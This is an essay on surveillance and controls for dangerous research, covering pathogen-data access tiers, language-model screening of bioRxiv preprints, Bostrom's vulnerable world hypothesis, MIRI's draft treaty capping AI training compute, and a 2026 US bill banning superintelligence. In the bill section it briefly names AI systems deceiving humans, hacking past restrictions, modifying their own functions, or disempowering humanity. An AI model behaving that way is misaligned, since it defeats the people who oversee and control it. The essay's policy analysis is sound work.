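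At the top two levels, scientists would send their programs to the data instead of downloading it, and would receive only results that had passed a safety check. Health researchers in England already analyse patient records in a similar way, though not for training large AI models.

The scheme involves both restricting information and monitoring people. Software might flag a scientist who downloaded far more than usual in the week before she left her employer, or who logged in from an unexpected country. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that this doesn't require reading her work. They also admit that nobody has good records of normal behaviour, so false positives are likely at first. Another method is to plant fake data, such as a protein that could never fold, and see who opens it. An honest scientist might open it too and waste months working on the protein.

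An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal to a neutral body. Bloomfield and colleagues want these protections because NIH committees can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, and scientists have found some decisions arbitrary. The controls would cover only new data and would lapse for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak. If Schauer was right that vague rules and mistakes with serious consequences deter lawful work, this design should deter less of it than secrecy orders or visa checks do.

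The definitions are not yet clear enough to achieve that. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise current US policy as too vague because it has scientists judge whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious. Yet their own definitions of all four restricted levels also begin with "reasonably anticipated". They expect the board to replace these definitions with lists of virus families and data types. The lowest restricted level is also broad and, read literally, covers a plant scientist who sequences a virus that infects tomatoes.

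At a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on such data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reports that they endorsed a framework, but the paper describes only general support for data controls. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, one of the paper's authors, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access to the data, but she objected to putting it online "where no one can track who downloads it".

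The scheme could still fail because it assumes that a model needs laboratory measurements of what mutations do before it can design a more dangerous virus. Some models already use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will grow, and public databases contain many sequences. If such models keep improving, controls on new measurements would burden virologists without stopping an attacker. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would then have to revise the levels. They also accept that the scheme can last only if every country with major biology laboratories adopts similar rules.

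### Scanning preprints for dual-use content

In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether software can find worrying papers that are already public. They screened about 52,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, where biologists post papers before journals review them. They combined a keyword filter with a language model that scored titles and abstracts in 17 categories: nine for dual-use research of concern, three for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential and five for governance. The categories follow US policy and the export lists of the Australia Group, a group of countries that tries to limit the spread of chemical and biological weapons.

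Sharma and colleagues found that knowledge close to dual-use research routinely appears in titles and abstracts. Papers often scored above the risk thresholds even when their purpose was to protect public health. This could mean useful research is often dangerous, or that the scan produces many false positives. The technical content of a paper, like that of a biologist's question to a chatbot, seldom reveals its purpose. Sharma and colleagues say they did not measure whether anyone could use the information to do harm.

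Their abstract gives no error rates. False positives would be fairly easy to count, because experts could read a sample of the flagged papers. Misses are harder. Suppose experts read 500 unflagged papers at random and found nothing dangerous. By a standard rule of thumb, the true share of dangerous papers could still be as high as

3 ÷ 500 = 0.6%,

which would be about 300 papers if 50,000 were unflagged. A keyword filter makes this worse if only papers with suspicious words reach the language model, because a dangerous paper in plain language would then never get a score.

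Sharma and colleagues want universities, funders and preprint servers to monitor titles and abstracts routinely, and to restrict access to high-risk methods while leaving summaries open. BioRxiv's staff already check submissions for biosecurity risks, and an automated scan could help them decide which to read closely. Scanning papers after publication would help much less, since other people would already have copies. Publishing a list of the highest-scoring papers would save an attacker some work.

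If funders saw the scores, authors would have a reason to make their abstracts vaguer. Some economists did something similar in 2025, when they stopped mentioning gender and race in their abstracts. Biologists could lower their scores just as easily by moving a sentence from the abstract to the main text. Abstracts would then be less useful to the monitor and to other scientists, who rely on them to find relevant work.

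### The vulnerable world hypothesis

These proposals cover a few kinds of biology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a much broader argument for surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

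His main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, but physicists did not know that before they did the research. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

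The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make such devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to solve global problems when countries' vital interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

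For a technology like the easy bomb, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some future discovery may make mass destruction cheap and simple.
2. Among billions of people, some would use it, and no punishment would deter them.
3. Secrecy only delays the danger, because other people will make the same discovery, and nobody can lock away materials as common as glass.
4. Reliable protection therefore requires states that can spot and stop almost anyone who starts to prepare an attack.

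Bostrom also considers making people less hostile, and finds that it would help surprisingly little. Halving the apocalyptic residual might cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. He reasons that nobody knows how many attackers a given technology would need. Suppose the number lies between one and a million, with every power of ten equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers then lowers the chance that there are enough of them by at most

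log₁₀ 2 ÷ 6 ≈ 5 percentage points.

If the range covers only three powers of ten, the same sum gives 10 points.

Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" describes a "high-tech panopticon", a term taken from Bentham's prison design, to show what sufficient policing might look like. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI would interpret the recordings in real time and pass anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who could question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Encryption would not hide much, because the cameras would record what people typed.

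If the tags cost about $140 per person per year, Bostrom writes, the whole world could be monitored for less than 1% of its output. With today's population the bill would be

8.3 billion × $140 ≈ $1.2 trillion a year,

which is indeed about 1% of world output. The $140 is an assumption about falling prices rather than an estimate from real equipment. The officers would add surprisingly little. If the AI raised one false alarm per person per year and each took ten minutes to check, about 770,000 officers could handle them all. Bostrom thinks the system might even save money by preventing ordinary crime.

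Bostrom does not recommend building the panopticon. He calls the danger a reason in favour of surveillance, but leaves open whether other reasons outweigh it. Critics sometimes miss this, as when *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presented the panopticon as his plan. After a commenter objected, the post's writer conceded that the wording had been sloppy. Bostrom suggests starting with narrower steps, such as background checks in some laboratories, better tracking of biological materials, and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies.

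Unlike the other proposals, Bostrom's panopticon is meant to detect people preparing attacks. He argues that, combined with strong global governance, it would make most further research safe to continue. In theory, a virologist could publish everything, because nobody could act on it unseen. It is less clear whether she would still have unusual ideas while wearing a camera around her neck.

### Objections to universal surveillance

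The first premise is hard to test. It covers every technology anyone might ever invent, so it is easy to accept and tells a government little about when to act. Bostrom himself regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Humanity's good record so far does not settle it. Suppose that history contains 100 inventions dangerous enough to count, and none was a black ball. By the same rule of thumb as before, the chance for each could still be as high as 3%. At that rate the chance of at least one black ball in the next 100 would be

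1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The true chance could also be close to zero.

Defence might also catch up with attack, and Bostrom accepts that a period of vulnerability ends once protection becomes affordable. No defence seems likely against a bomb that anyone can build, but vaccines, air filters and early detection could make an engineered virus much less deadly. Such defences depend on research into the same viruses. The bird flu experiments helped officials recognise dangerous strains, and officials would have lost that help if a monitor had blocked the experiments. The wartime secrecy orders delayed later inventions by people who had nothing to do with the secret ones. Bostrom would favour protective technologies over dangerous ones, but a single experiment can advance both.

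Even a very accurate system could make serious errors. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be at least 8,300 people today. If all of them tried to cause devastation, a system that stopped 99.9% would still miss about eight, and one success might be enough. He also predicts that after the loss of a few cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. At that ratio, 830,000 people would be wrongly detained, or one in 10,000, so a system that wrongly detained a larger share of the population would exceed what he expects the public to accept.

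The danger of abuse seems to me the strongest objection. Bostrom grants that universal surveillance could protect despots and make people "more guarded and blandly conventional". He still sees a case for building the system early and leaving it switched off, because a new danger might leave only days to respond. But any government that felt threatened would be strongly tempted to switch on cameras that everyone already wore around their necks. Bostrom replies that the system could require several independent bodies to agree before anyone used it, and that a careful system might forestall a worse one built in a panic. Both are possible. But in 2025, within months of taking office, US officials used ordinary grant descriptions and visa rules to act against research and speech they disliked. Judges ruled against some of these measures the same year, but by then scholars had lost grants and one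 student had spent six weeks in detention. If a world government controlled the surveillance system, there might be no court that could rule against it.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Bostrom mentions a race to build superintelligent AI as a possible real example of his problem, because a leading developer may have to choose between releasing an unsafe system and losing to someone more reckless. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty to prevent such a race, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI is a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition.

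The treaty would ban training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to be monitored. Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and keep it where inspectors could check its use.

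A limit on chips alone would weaken over time. An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 16 of them would reach the treaty's limit in

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

or five years. If better algorithms made training ten times as efficient, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in six months, and no inspector would have seen them.

For this reason the treaty would also ban some research, including work on better or more efficient ways to create advanced AI models, methods for training across scattered computers or on consumer hardware, new approaches to AI beyond today's machine learning, and better AI chips. To enforce the ban, governments and an international body would interview researchers, place auditors in organisations that might do such work, protect whistleblowers and share intelligence. Existing AI applications could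 stay in use.

These bans would cover much of an ordinary academic field, so their breadth would matter more than false positives. A biosecurity scan is meant to find a few papers among tens of thousands, whereas a large share of machine-learning papers are about making models better or cheaper. A graduate student who found a way for a small hospital to train a model on its own computers could be breaking the treaty.

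Scher and colleagues accept that their proposal would stop useful work. They think the alternative is worse, and anyone who shares their estimate of the danger should probably agree. Someone who considers extinction unlikely will think the treaty gives up medical and scientific progress and grants governments great power over researchers. In the United States, a ban on publishing algorithms would also be subject to the law on prior restraint, and the Supreme Court has held that a treaty cannot override the Constitution. Scher and colleagues also say the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

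### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a US bill with a similar aim in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Earlier that month, their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The version announced on September 23 covers AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

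The bill also bans "precursor" traits, which matter more for research today. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first of six, "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include the ability to hack past restrictions, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify the system's own functions. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits, including inside a company.

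The ban is on systems, so an economist or mathematician could apparently still publish a paper about how to build one. It would be more likely to affect people who experiment on models. Safety researchers sometimes train a small model to deceive them to learn how to detect deception, and read literally, the ban would cover that model. It could also cover an open-weight model on a student's computer if the model was good enough at AI research.

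Government staff would watch for violations mainly by inspecting models. Companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would monitor the most advanced systems for dangerous abilities at every stage, and could order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, change it or disable it. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years for reckless violations. An independent researcher would therefore face the same maximum sentence as a company executive, but would not have a company's legal department.

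Reason's main criticism is that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. The sponsors wrote in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", which is close to the wording of the first banned trait. The bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" (AI that repeatedly builds better AI) only once and never defines it, although Casar has presented it as a main target. He has since suggested a bill on that subject alone. He says that the current bill would not pause all AI, and that he hopes AI will lead to medical breakthroughs. It would be hard to allow those breakthroughs while banning recursive self-improvement if the same system could design drugs and speed up AI research.

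Supporters think the industry has shown that it cannot restrain itself. Casar said that no other industry sets its own level of acceptable risk. Some employees of AI companies agree. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who spoke for himself, told the Associated Press that the current path would most likely lead to an "existential catastrophe for humanity" (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

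President Trump takes the opposite view, saying that whoever wins the race to superintelligence wins. A ban in one country would leave others free to continue, so the bill directs the government to seek international agreements. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that also worries about superintelligence, praised the sponsors but called for a more measured approach. The bill was still in committee in November and had little chance of passing in the Congress where it was introduced.

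### Monitoring chips, people or papers

Chips are the easiest of the three to monitor. Only a few companies make the most advanced ones, and a large data centre is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity and cooling. Inspectors can count chips without reading anyone's drafts. Sanders had already introduced a bill to control hardware in March 2026. According to congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, it would stop the construction and upgrading of large AI data centres until Congress passed safety and other laws, and would restrict exports of AI hardware to countries without similar laws.

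Counting chips also spares most independent researchers, who own too few to matter. Monitoring becomes more intrusive when inspectors want to know what the chips are doing. A record of how much computing a customer used reveals little, but a record of the programs and data could expose a company's trade secrets or a hospital's patient information. An inspection system would have to prove that nobody was training a banned model and reveal nothing else.

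Monitoring researchers is more likely to frighten them than scanning their papers. A researcher who has to explain to an auditor why she left an AI company, or what she discusses with former colleagues, may prefer a different field even if she has never broken a rule. Scanning papers is cheaper but finds only what researchers choose to publish. If they risked prison by publishing, the people closest to a dangerous result would be the first to stop posting papers, and the scan would mostly catch those who had not realised that the rule applied to them.

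*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), on AI systems that do research, recommends controls on dangerous capabilities, users and actions rather than on whole fields. Controls on chips fit this advice reasonably well for AI, as controls on DNA synthesis do for biology, because in both cases an idea needs physical equipment before it can do harm. Cryptography needed no special equipment, and the NSA failed to contain it. Training the most capable AI models still takes enormous numbers of chips, but every gain in efficiency makes AI research a little less dependent on them and so a little harder to contain.
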